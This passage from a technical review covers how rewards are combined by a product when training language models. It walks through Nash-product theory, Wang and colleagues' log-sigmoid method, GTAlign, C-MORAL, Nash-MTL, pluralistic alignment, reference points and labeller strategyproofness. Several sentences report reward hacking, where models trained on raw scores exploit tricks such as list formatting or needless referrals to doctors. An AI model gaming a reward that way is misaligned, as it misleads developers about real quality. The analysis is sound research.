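Multiplying first is the easier option when a model gives a single response to each prompt, but it is harder when an agent takes many actions and its rewards add up over an episode, such as a week of deliveries. Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest average product of totals is then *APX-hard*, which means that no efficient algorithm can guarantee getting arbitrarily close to the best result unless P = NP.

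The proof uses the problem of dividing indivisible items among people to maximize the product of their satisfactions, which is known to be hard. If an agent sees one item at a time and chooses who gets it, finding its best policy efficiently would also solve the division problem efficiently. The result holds even if nothing in the environment is random and the agent knows exactly how it works.

Averaging before multiplying removes this difficulty. The agent can give an item to one person half the time and to another person the rest of the time, so the items are in effect divisible. More generally, each party's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The logarithm of the product is then a concave function of these frequencies, so it has a single peak that standard methods can find.

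*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* proves that when the environment is unknown, the total shortfall in the product of averages during learning can grow exponentially with the number of parties n. This is partly because the product itself can be as large as Hⁿ if an episode has H steps and each reward is at most 1 per step. The paper's upper bound on the shortfall, as a share of that maximum, grows only in proportion to n.

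An agent that maximizes the product of people's total rewards also needs to remember what each person has already received. Suppose one of two people, chosen at random, gets a dessert, and the agent then decides who gets the next one. If it remembers who got the first, it can always give the second to the other person, for a product of 1. Otherwise, the same person gets both desserts half the time, and the average product is at most 0.5.

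Fan and colleagues therefore developed Welfare Q-Learning, which records the rewards each party has received so far and estimates what each would receive in future after each possible action. It then chooses the action with the highest product of the parties' total rewards, past and future. They prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. In a simulation where an agent collects gold, gems and swords, they increased the reward for swords to 50. An agent trained on a weighted sum switched to collecting swords and ignored gems, while the Welfare Q-Learning agent collected much the same mixture as before.

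*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh et al., 2026) extended this line of work to learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The method includes the rewards so far in the description of the agent's situation, and rewards each action by how much it changes the product of the totals. If the first action gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1), the product stays at 0 and then rises to 1, so the second action earns the whole reward. These rewards always add up to the final product, so ordinary algorithms can work with them. But the agent now has to distinguish every combination of past rewards, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly, so the hardness result still stands. The method can also average several such quantities over episodes and combine the averages with a second product, which lets a developer ask for balance both within each episode and across episodes.

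## What happened when several reward models were combined by a product?

In three sets of experiments, models trained on a product of rewards did better than models trained on a sum. All three used the per-response product, which multiplies the scores of each response before averaging. A fourth set included Nash-MTL, which multiplies the gains of each update. In that set, the outcome depended more on the language model than on the rule for combining rewards.

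### Multiplying the chances of being good enough

The earliest of these experiments date from 2024. Wang and colleagues wanted responses that are both helpful and harmless, and they arrived at a product through probability instead of bargaining theory. They call a response good on some quality if a person would prefer it, on that quality, to a reference response to the same prompt. The aim is to sample from the starting model's responses but keep only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response, given that it is good, is proportional to

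(its probability under the starting model) × (the probability that it is good).

Training with a penalty of strength 1 gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward). The two expressions match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. The Bradley–Terry formula gives that probability as σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the response's score minus the reference response's score, so the reward is log σ(g). Weakening the penalty makes the selection stricter.

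With two qualities, a response should be good on both. The reward models give only the two separate probabilities, so Wang and colleagues assume that people's judgements of a given response on one quality are independent of their judgements on the other. The probability of being good on both is then σ(g₁) × σ(g₂), and the reward is

log σ(g₁) + log σ(g₂).

This is the logarithm of a product, although it looks like a sum of rewards. The independence assumption rules out only a link between the judgements of the same response, so helpful responses can still be more harmful in general. Such a link is plausible, though, because a labeller who misreads a response may mark it down on both qualities. If a response has a 60 per cent chance of being good on each quality, independence implies a 36 per cent chance that it is good on both, but the true chance could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

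Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses. The first beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both qualities, while the second beats it 45 per cent of the time on one quality and 99 per cent on the other. The gaps in score from the reference are 2.2 and 2.2 for the first response and −0.2 and 4.6 for the second. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so training on the plain sum favours neither. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the product makes the first, more balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the second as it was in the starting model.

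This product differs from Nash's. A response that only matches the reference on both qualities has gains of zero, so its Nash product is zero, but here it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each factor is always positive and approaches zero only when the response would almost always lose to the reference, so responses with negative gains don't have to be excluded. Well below the reference, log σ(g) is almost equal to g, so very bad responses compare much as they would under a plain sum. Well above it, log σ(g) is close to zero, so further improvement adds almost nothing. Going from beating the reference 99 per cent of the time to 99.9 per cent makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

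Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't affect the product, because the reference response's score shifts by the same amount. Rescaling the scores does affect it, because σ gives the right probability only if the scores keep the unit that the labels gave them. Suppose response P beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on the first quality and 50 per cent on the second, while response Q beats it 60 and 70 per cent of the time. P has the higher product, 0.45 against 0.42. If labellers had judged the first quality twice as erratically, the score gaps on that quality would halve, and the 90 and 60 per cent would become 75 and 55. Q would then have the higher product, 0.385 against 0.375, although neither response had changed. The Nash product of the gains is higher for Q in both cases, because P gains nothing on the second quality.

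### Flattening or multiplying?

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with two reward models of 220 million parameters each, both trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. They first trained for one quality at a time, using the canned refusals and 85th-percentile scores described earlier as references. The transformed reward did better than the raw score at every distance from the starting model, as judged by a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2, neither of which was used in training. Training on raw scores also led the model to use tricks to raise its score, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a doctor or a lawyer. The transformed reward reduced both habits.

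So the transformation helps even with a single reward model, but only when both of its parts are used. Subtracting alone, without the log-sigmoid, made no difference on helpfulness, and applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than the raw score.

Wang and colleagues also compared the product with a weighted sum of raw scores when combining helpfulness and harmlessness. They tried nine weightings of the sum and reported the best. A response counted as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median response on both qualities. The product won more often at every distance from the starting model, and the sum's results got worse once training had moved the model far from it.

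Some of that advantage must come from the flattening of high scores. To see what remained, Wang and colleagues also left the model untrained, drew up to 191 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined reward. This leaves much less room for exploiting a reward model's errors, and the product still did better. This is their best evidence for multiplication, but the test favored the product, because the reference scores in this version were the starting model's medians and so the product rewarded almost exactly what the test counted as a win. A sum of the two probabilities would have been a more informative comparison, since it also flattens high scores but doesn't multiply.

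The product still needed tuning, but Wang and colleagues adjusted the references instead of weighting the two terms. A low reference for one quality is easy to beat, so training soon turns to the other. In the reinforcement learning runs, the best weighted sum had put 60 per cent of the weight on helpfulness, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

### The user's welfare times the model's

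The two parties in *GTAlign* are the user and the language model. The reward is the square root of the product of their welfare scores, and each score is a weighted sum whose weights the developers set by hand.

| Ingredient | Weight in user's welfare | Weight in model's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning before the answer | 0.3 | none |
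| Correct format of the reasoning | none | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | none | 0.2 |

As part of its reasoning, the model fills in the payoff table before it answers, estimating how well a direct answer, a clarifying question, or an answer with a follow-up question would suit each party.

Within each factor, a good score on one component can make up for a bad score on another. If an answer is wrong but perfect in every other respect, the user's welfare is 0.5, the model's is 0.6, and the reward is 0.55. A plain average of the two would also give 0.55. A bad score for answer quality therefore can't bring the reward close to zero by itself, unlike a bad safety rating in OpenAI's training. Answer quality also counts toward both factors, which pulls the two scores together and leaves less imbalance for multiplication to penalize.

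The developers justify taking the square root of the product by three conditions: it treats the parties alike, rewards any improvement for either, and gives zero if either gets zero. The harmonic mean also meets all three, so they don't single out the product. A requirement that the choice of units not matter would have ruled out the harmonic mean, but the developers don't appeal to it, and both welfare scores run from 0 to 1 by construction.

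*GTAlign* does include a direct comparison of product and sum, in its main results. The developers trained the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on four different rewards and tested it on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. Averaged over the four tasks, the results were:

| Reward used in training | User's welfare | Model's welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's welfare only | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
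| Model's welfare only | 0.41 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| Square root of the product | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.29 |

The headline result is a gain of 7.2 per cent in the square root of the product, which one of the four models had trained on. The separate results for the user's and the model's welfare are more informative. Compared with the sum, the product improved the user's welfare and left the model's about the same. Compared response by response, the product-trained model did better on one measure and no worse on the other in 488 of 1,152 cases, while the sum-trained model did so in 78.

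Oddly, the product-trained model also had the highest *sum* on each of the four tasks. If training on the sum had fully worked, no other model could have beaten it there. So the product may have been easier to learn from, rather than leading to a different compromise. Chance is another possibility, since there is only one figure per task and no margin of error. The tests of the hand-set weights give some idea of how much results vary by chance. Several settings appear twice, and their results on another measure of performance differ by up to 2.9 percentage points.

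Two further details limit what *GTAlign* can show about multiplication. In the training prompt, the developers ask the model to choose the type of reply with the largest total payoff, so only the reward uses the product. Three human raters gave the final model 4.15 out of 5 and a version without reinforcement learning 3.73, but they didn't rate the model trained on the sum.

### Products of molecular properties

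A drug candidate usually has some properties that need improving and others that are already good enough. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to edit molecules, written as strings of text, to improve the weak properties and preserve the good ones. Each task involves three to five properties, such as liver toxicity or the ability to reach the brain.

Their reward gives each property a score between 0 and 1. If a property needs improving, its score follows a sigmoid that equals 0.5 at the target value and is steeper when the required improvement is smaller. If a property should stay the same, its score is the product of two sigmoids, which forms a plateau around the original value. The reward is the geometric mean of the N scores, which is their product raised to the power 1/N.

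Gao and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it behaves like a smooth version of the minimum. When two scores are 0.1 and 0.9, raising the lower one slightly adds nine times as much to the reward as raising the higher one by the same amount. They also argue that a sum drives training towards extreme solutions because of the shape of the frontier between competing properties, but this depends on which way the frontier bends. The compromise M has a higher sum than the extremes A and B, but if the weaker policy L replaces M, either extreme has the higher sum.

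The two means were tested on Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. An edit succeeds if every weak property improves by the required margin and every other property stays within its margin. Strict success requires every property to reach a high standard.

| Reward | Success | Strict success | Similarity to original molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
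| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean, sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| Sum of standardised rewards | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Soft minimum of standardised rewards | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| Soft minimum, sigmoid scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse, apparently because it improved the easy properties at the expense of the rest. Replacing it with the geometric mean raised the success rate by more than 15 points, the largest difference between a sum and a product in any of these experiments.

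Differences in units may explain part of the gap. The required improvement is 1.0 for one property, a score based on how readily the molecule dissolves in fat, and 0.1 or 0.2 for all the others. If the rewards without sigmoids used the properties' own units, a typical improvement in that property would have counted for five to ten times as much in the arithmetic mean as one in any other property. The geometric mean avoids this problem. The comparison doesn't include an arithmetic mean of the sigmoid scores, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from units and how much from balance.

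The sigmoids then added another 9 points to the geometric mean. They move the zero of each score and stop rewarding a property once it has comfortably passed its target. The choice of zero and the shape of the curve seem to have mattered a good deal to the product, since units already cancelled and so can't explain the improvement. However, the developer has to specify a target and a margin for every property to use the sigmoids.

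As in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the measure of success favours a product, because one failed property makes the whole result a failure. That is reasonable for drugs, where a molecule that is effective but toxic is useless. A more serious limitation is that the same software predicted the properties in training and in the final test, so the results would look just as good if the model had learned to exploit the software's errors.

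### Standardising each reward separately

The methods in the last three rows of the table build on GDPO, a method from Liu and colleagues. GDPO standardises each reward within a group of responses, adds the results, and then standardises the totals across the whole batch so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO's standardisation removes both scale and shift, including a different shift for every prompt, which a product of raw scores can't do. But the result then depends on which other responses the model produced. Suppose four responses have safety ratings of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97. After standardising, the last one has a safety score of −1.5, as if it were seriously unsafe. In a product of raw ratings, the same shortfall would lower the result by only 2 per cent. And because GDPO still adds the rewards, a standardised score of 2 on one reward offsets −2 on another.

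Gao and colleagues replaced the addition with a *soft minimum*. For two standardised scores a₁ and a₂ it is

−log(e^(−a₁) + e^(−a₂)).

The lower score dominates this expression. Scores of 2 and −2 give −2.02, while two scores of 0 give −0.69, so the balanced response scores higher. A geometric mean wouldn't work here, because standardised scores are often negative. On raw scores, a soft minimum would depend on both scale and shift. Multiplying all the scores by a large number brings it close to a plain minimum, and adding a constant to one reward can change which reward is the lowest. Standardising first removes both problems, but the result then depends on the group of responses, as it does in GDPO. The "worst" reward is the one on which a response does worst relative to its group, even if every response in the group is excellent on it.

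The soft minimum did about as well as the product. With sigmoid scores, its success rate was 47.0 per cent on Mistral, against 48.9 for the geometric mean, and 43.4 per cent on Llama, against 40.3. Both did far better than the sums. The improvement seems to come from putting extra weight on the weakest property, and multiplication is only one way to do that.

### Nash-MTL on language models

None of these experiments involved Nash-MTL, but *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, by Yining Lu and Meng Jiang, compares it with eight other methods, including a plain sum. In the main experiments, the model solves mathematics problems and gets three rewards, each 0 or 1. One is for a correct answer, one for a clear layout, and one for a response shorter than the average length so far in training. Shorter responses lower that average, so later responses must be shorter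 to earn the third reward.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nash-MTL didn't stop the rewards from interfering with one another. Accuracy rose early in training and then fell, while the responses became clearer and shorter. One of the nine methods failed to learn the task, and the other eight lost 10 to 42 percentage points from their peak accuracy. Training on accuracy alone ended at 54 per cent correct, and training on the plain sum of all three rewards ended at 36 per cent. On a version of the model already tuned to follow instructions, all eight methods ended with lower accuracy than before training.

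The same procedure gave a different result on the newer Qwen3-1.7B, where Nash-MTL improved all three rewards, while accuracy under the plain sum fell 20 points from its peak. This is the comparison most favourable to Nash-MTL, but six of the other methods also improved all three rewards, and most of them don't multiply anything. The results also come from single training runs. When Lu and Jiang switched to GRPO, the plain sum no longer caused a drop on this model.

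One comparison was repeated three times, on a task that tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The "helpfulness" reward in this task only counts words, up to 150, so it conflicts with the reward for short responses.

| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |

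The product of the three averages is 0.45 for the plain sum and 0.41 for Nash-MTL, so the sum did slightly better even when measured by the product. Nash-MTL reached very different compromises from one run to the next, with a spread of 0.31 in helpfulness. This fits the earlier point that a series of small bargains can end in different places depending on the route, although noise in the gradients could produce the same pattern.

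These experiments were a weak test of Nash-MTL's main strength, correcting large mismatches of units, because all the rewards ran from 0 to 1. Lu and Jiang also measured the angles between the gradients of the different rewards during training with several rewards, and found that they seldom pointed in opposing directions. The comparison didn't include a per-response product or a product of averages, so it provides no evidence about either.

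Lu and Jiang offer a way to predict how training on such products will change each reward at the next step. When training takes a small step towards a higher combined score, each reward changes in proportion to its covariance with that score, measured over the model's current responses. A reward rises if the responses that score well on it also tend to have high combined scores. If a model gives responses A, M and B equally often and is trained on the per-response product, the covariances with the product are 0.03 for reward 1 and 0.01 for reward 2, so both rise. Adding 2 to every score on reward 1 changes its covariance to −0.29, so the first step lowers reward 1.

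The rule holds only for one small step at a time. In the mathematics experiments with the plain sum, accuracy had a negative covariance with the combined score on fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang suspect that the remaining cause lies in the models themselves, for example in how much probability a model already assigns to the best response. That would explain why the two generations of Qwen behaved so differently under the same rules.

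## What does the product do when the rewards belong to groups of people?

Multiplying rewards for qualities such as helpfulness and safety favours responses that do well on all of them. If each reward instead belongs to a group of people, the product determines how much each group gives up for the others. Multiplying also requires a zero point for each group's reward, and people's comparisons of responses don't determine one.

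Zhong, Gao and colleagues developed a theory of how to learn several groups' rewards from comparisons and then multiply them (*Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, first posted in March 2024 and since revised). They call each person or group a *party* and assume the developer knows which party made each comparison.

### How pooling hides the compromise

Many developers fit a single reward model to everybody's comparisons. Zhong and colleagues illustrate what this can lose with three responses and a population split into two equal halves. Response A is worth (1, 0) to the two halves, B is worth (0, 1), and a halfway response, H, is worth (0.5, 0.5). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first half prefers A to H 62 per cent of the time and the second half 38 per cent, so the two responses tie at 50 per cent in the pooled data. The other pairs also tie, so a single reward model gives all three responses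 the same score. A random choice between them can then produce A or B, each of which is worth nothing to half the population.

If the developer keeps track of the parties and learns two rewards, their product is 0.25 for H and 0 for the other two responses. Learning separate rewards isn't enough to distinguish H, because adding them gives 1 for all three responses.

### Learning a reward for each party

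Zhong and colleagues describe each prompt and response by d numbers, called features, which could come from the inner layers of a language model. A party's reward is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. To reduce the data needed, they assume that every party's weights combine the same r patterns. In their main simulation, 24 parties have weights on 24 features, which makes 576 unknown numbers. Using three shared patterns reduces this to 144, with 72 for the patterns and 72 for how the parties combine them.

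The method first finds the patterns and weights that best explain all the comparisons. It then draws a *confidence set* around each party's estimated weights, containing the other weights that the data leave plausible. The set is narrow for features that the party's comparisons cover well and wide for the rest. Finally, the method gives each policy the lowest Nash product that any plausible rewards allow, and picks the policy for which this figure is highest:

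maximise over policies: the minimum over plausible rewards of (V₁ × V₂ × … × V_M)^(1/M),

where M is the number of parties. This pessimism stops the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data say little about it.

Since the values are all positive, the minimum uses each party's lowest plausible value, which in effect subtracts a margin for uncertainty from that party's value. If the margin were the same for every policy, this would be equivalent to raising the party's reference value. Pessimism can therefore give extra influence to parties with poor data, although Zhong and colleagues present it only as protection against error.

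They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's score falls short of the best possible by at most a constant factor times

C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, so halving the error takes four times as many. The first term, r², comes from learning how one party combines the patterns. The second comes from learning the patterns themselves, and it shrinks as M grows because the parties share them. The third comes from requiring the guarantee to cover every party at once. C* measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give, for the party with the worst coverage. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can always achieve an error below roughly C* × √(r/n), so their method might be improvable by a factor of about √r.

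The same bound holds for maximising the sum of the parties' values or the smallest value, so by this measure the product is no harder to learn than either. But the proof requires each party to provide many more comparisons than there are features, and language models can have thousands of features.

The simulation had three types of party and three prompts, each with nine possible responses. The joint method came closer to the best Nash product than learning each party's reward separately did. Two methods that pooled the comparisons, including one that gave all the parties equal weight, still had a large error however much data they received. The results support keeping the parties' preferences separate rather than pooling them, but Zhong and colleagues didn't train a language model this way.

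### The constant that keeps values positive

The constant in each reward, which Zhong and colleagues call C₀, is the same for all parties and large enough to keep every value positive. It cancels from every comparison, but they acknowledge that different constants may lead to different best policies and that their guarantees hold only for a fixed constant.

The earlier compromise L, worth (0.4, 0.4), shows how much the constant can matter. Suppose there is one prompt. Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that don't randomise, so the policy must always give A, always give B or always give L.

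| Constant added to both rewards | Product for A or B | Product for L | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | L |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | L |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.44 | tie |
| 1.1 | 2.31 | 2.25 | A or B |

With a constant c, L's product is c² + 0.8c + 0.16, and the product for A or B is c² + c, so L is best only if c is below 0.8. But Zhong and colleagues require the constant to exceed a bound on the size of all possible rewards. That bound can't be less than the largest actual score, here 1, so every constant they allow rules out L. Shifting the scores to run from −0.5 to 0.5 would leave the comparisons unchanged, but with suitable features a constant of 0.6 would then be large enough, and L would win.

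The constant also makes the units matter again. Zhong and colleagues recommend the Nash product because differences in scale can't let one party dominate. That is true if the rescaling includes the constant. But the scale of a learned reward depends on how consistently people choose, and the constant doesn't change with it. In the example with A, H and B, suppose the second party chooses more consistently, so its learned scores double to 0, 1 and 2. The product is (0.5 + c)(1 + c) for H and c(2 + c) for B. B wins whenever c is above 1, and here c has to be above 2, so the method no longer picks the compromise it was meant to find, because one party answered more consistently.

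A smaller constant would help compromises, but it would make the product more sensitive to errors, because a geometric mean changes steeply when one value is near zero. Zhong and colleagues mention the bargaining version, which subtracts a separate reference value for each party, but their guarantees apply to the version with a shared constant.

### Other ways to fix the zero

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, by Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan, avoids the added constant by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1. It proves that only the product of values, or a function that ranks policies the same way, satisfies four axioms. Three of them are efficiency, equal treatment and the form of continuity described earlier. The fourth requires the ranking of two policies to be the same in two problems if the ratio between each party's values under those policies is the same in both.

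The ratio axiom rules out the main alternatives, such as maximising the smallest value, which also violates efficiency. But ratios are meaningful only if the zero point is meaningful. The theorem therefore explains why someone who already trusts the zeros should multiply the values, but it doesn't help find those zeros.

Mandal and Gan also prove that, with n parties, maximising the product gives each party at least 1/n of the value it would get under the policy that maximises the smallest value. With A, M and B, that policy gives both parties 0.67, so each is guaranteed only 0.33, but maximising the product gives them 0.8 and 0.6.

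Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, allow any weighted power mean with a power of at most 1, a family that includes the sum, the product and the minimum. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and some upper limit, and that a known base policy earns the same average reward, C, on every objective. The second assumption puts zero, the reference point, C points below the base policy's average on each reward. As with Zhong and colleagues' constant, a point may mean something different on each reward.

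In this framework, groups share the same objectives, such as harmlessness and humour, but weight them differently. Each group has a target set, which contains every combination of rewards that it would find good enough. Training repeatedly finds the point in the target set nearest to the model's current rewards, and uses the direction towards that point to weight the rewards in an ordinary sum. To satisfy several groups at once, training aims for outcomes that lie in all their target sets.

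Xiong and Singh tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The reward models sometimes gave negative scores, so a baseline that combined the rewards directly replaced every negative score with 0. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the baseline ended 1.31 points from the target, compared with 0.015 for their method. They suspect that training stalled because a reward stuck at 0 gives no signal about how to improve. With two groups, their method got closer to the shared target than a rival in seven of ten tests. The experiments show that negative scores are awkward to handle, but they don't test the product, because they all used a power of ½ or the minimum.

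### Voting over possible policies

Alamdari and colleagues reject Nash welfare because adding a constant to one person's rewards can change the result, and they use votes instead. As in quantile fairness, a person's rank for a policy is the share of all possible policies that they consider worse. To measure these shares, the method describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The set of all policies then forms a geometric shape, and each share is a fraction of its volume.

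Familiar voting rules then apply. The *Borda count* picks the policy with the highest total rank. An *approval* rule with a threshold of 90 per cent picks the policy that the most people place in their top tenth. The *max-quantile* rule picks the policy whose lowest rank is highest. The *proportional veto core* is a further condition that gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. For example, 30 per cent of the people can block a policy if they all prefer to it every policy in a set containing more than 70 per cent of the volume.

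When the options are A, M, B and their mixtures, the Borda count picks M, as Nash's rule does. The max-quantile rule picks a policy that acts as M 91 per cent of the time and as B otherwise, with values of about (0.73, 0.63). Each party prefers this policy to two thirds of the mixtures.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each person cares about some of the warehouses and loses points when something goes wrong there. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor so that the units differed between people. To measure the outcomes, they rescaled each person's values so that the person's worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. A Gini index of 0 means everyone does equally well.

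| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Largest minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum and the minimum did badly, as one would expect of rules that use raw scores with mismatched units. But the experiment uses Nash welfare only to measure the results. A rule that maximised it would, by definition, have scored at least as high as any other rule in both Nash columns. The scale and shift of each person's rewards also wouldn't affect it, because the rescaling makes each person's worst policy the reference point. Alamdari and colleagues' objection therefore applies to a product of raw rewards, like the one with a shared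 constant, and the experiment doesn't show that voting is better than a Nash product with an explicit reference point.

Voting also takes more computation. Estimating the volumes meant sampling 500,000 random policies, which took up to two hours on 20 processors for a problem with only 243 situations and six actions. Finding the winner then took less than ten minutes. The max-quantile policy is easy to find once the volumes are known, but Alamdari and colleagues prove that approval voting is NP-hard for thresholds above 87.5 per cent. They say new algorithms are needed to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions; a language model chooses among far more possible responses than that.

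### Group size

Zhong and colleagues give all parties equal exponents and describe this as a normative choice. Equal exponents make the result depend on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose A, M and B are available again and the reference point is (0, 0). With two parties, the Nash solution is M, with values (0.8, 0.6). If the developer splits the second group into two halves with identical preferences, the product becomes V₁ × V₂ × V₂, which counts that group twice. The best policy now acts as M five times out of six and as B otherwise, which raises the second group's value from 0.6 to 0.67 and lowers the first group's from 0.8 to 0.67.

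Making each group's exponent proportional to its population removes this advantage. If each group has 50 people, the product is V₁^50 × V₂^50. If the second group then splits into two groups of 25, their factors are V₂^25 × V₂^25, which equals V₂^50, so M remains the best policy. However, small groups lose much of their protection. If the first group has 90 per cent of the population, the solution is (0.9, 0.3). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (0.67, 0.67) in all these cases, because it does not depend on how many people or groups share a reward.

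*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats equal weighting and population weighting as reflecting different normative priorities, so better data can't settle which to use. Equal exponents make sense if each group has standing of its own, like a country in a negotiation. If the groups are clusters that an algorithm found in the data, population exponents are easier to defend, because the number of clusters may be arbitrary.

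Population exponents still don't treat a group as a collection of individuals. If a group's two members value a policy at 1 and 0, their average is 0.5, and with an exponent of 2 the group contributes 0.25 to the product. Multiplying the members' values would give 0. Fitting one reward to a divided group can also hide a compromise between its members, just as pooling everyone's comparisons can hide one across the population.

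Group membership can also be ambiguous, and people's preferences may change, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out. If someone belongs to several groups, population exponents count that person more than once unless the developer divides their weight among the groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead aims to give every group named in advance, even when the groups overlap, welfare comparable to what that group's own best lottery would provide.

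Some developers may want to favour a group regardless of its size. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, do this when deciding whose preferences to collect from humans instead of predicting them with AI. They score how accurately the training data represent each person, add 0.5 to each score, and combine the results with a weighted power mean. In the logarithmic case, which their experiments did not use, this amounts to a product with the weights as exponents. A person's priority is then their weight divided by the sum of their score and 0.5. With equal weights, someone with a score of 0.5 gets 1.4 times the priority of someone with 0.9, compared with 1.8 times without the constant. Adding a constant therefore also weakens the product's preference for people who are doing badly.

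### Misreporting

So far, we have assumed that people report their preferences honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who may lie to influence the final policy. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues nor *MaxMin-RLHF* is strategyproof. In the worst case, one dishonest labeller can make the pessimistic method choose a policy with almost no average welfare, although an excellent policy is available. In their example, a labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

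Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproof methods have a serious drawback of their own. With k labellers, the worst-case average welfare under any such method is at most 1/k of the best possible. The proof uses the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one labeller or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

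These results concern average welfare, but lying can also benefit a party under the Nash product. In the example of A, M and B, suppose the second party claims that M is worth only 0.4 instead of 0.6. The Nash solution then chooses B one time in six, which raises the second party's true value from 0.6 to 0.67 and lowers the first party's from 0.8 to 0.67. Claiming a value just above 0.2 would raise the second party's true value to almost 0.75. But if it claims less than 0.2, M looks worse than a coin toss between A and B, so the rule tosses the coin and the second party gets only 0.5.

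A party that lies by multiplying all its scores by the same factor gains nothing if the reference point is a fixed response, because the factor cancels. The lie can help if the reference point is the constant used by Zhong and colleagues, as the example with A, H and B showed. A party could then gain influence just by pretending to be more certain in all its comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature, combined with pessimism. An extreme labeller can't move a median far by becoming more extreme. The most that a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller. The chosen policy also approaches the best one for average welfare as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, provided there are enough comparisons per labeller. However, the proof assumes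 that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is unlikely for features of text such as length and detail. The method is also designed to maximise average welfare, so a developer who adopts it gives up maximising the product of rewards.

Alamdari and colleagues expect that no reasonable rule in their framework is strategyproof either. But they think manipulation would be difficult if the developer inferred people's rewards from their behaviour instead of asking them, because people would have to act against their own preferences in just the right way to change the result.

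## How can the reference point be chosen?

Comparisons between responses don't determine a reference point, so a developer who multiplies rewards has to choose one some other way. The table shows the result of using each of four candidates when the available policies are A, M, B and their mixtures.

| Reference point | Where it could come from | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | each party's worst outcome | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.67, 0.67) |
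| (0.5, 0.5) | a coin toss between the parties' favourite policies | (0.75, 0.625) | (0.70, 0.65) |
| (0.7, 0.1) | a starting model that is already good on reward 1 | (0.83, 0.50) | (0.86, 0.43) |
| (0.1, 0.8) | a starting model that is already good on reward 2 | (0.25, 0.875) | (0.25, 0.875) |

Under Nash's rule, the first party gets 0.83 with one of the two starting models and 0.25 with the other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution varies just as widely.

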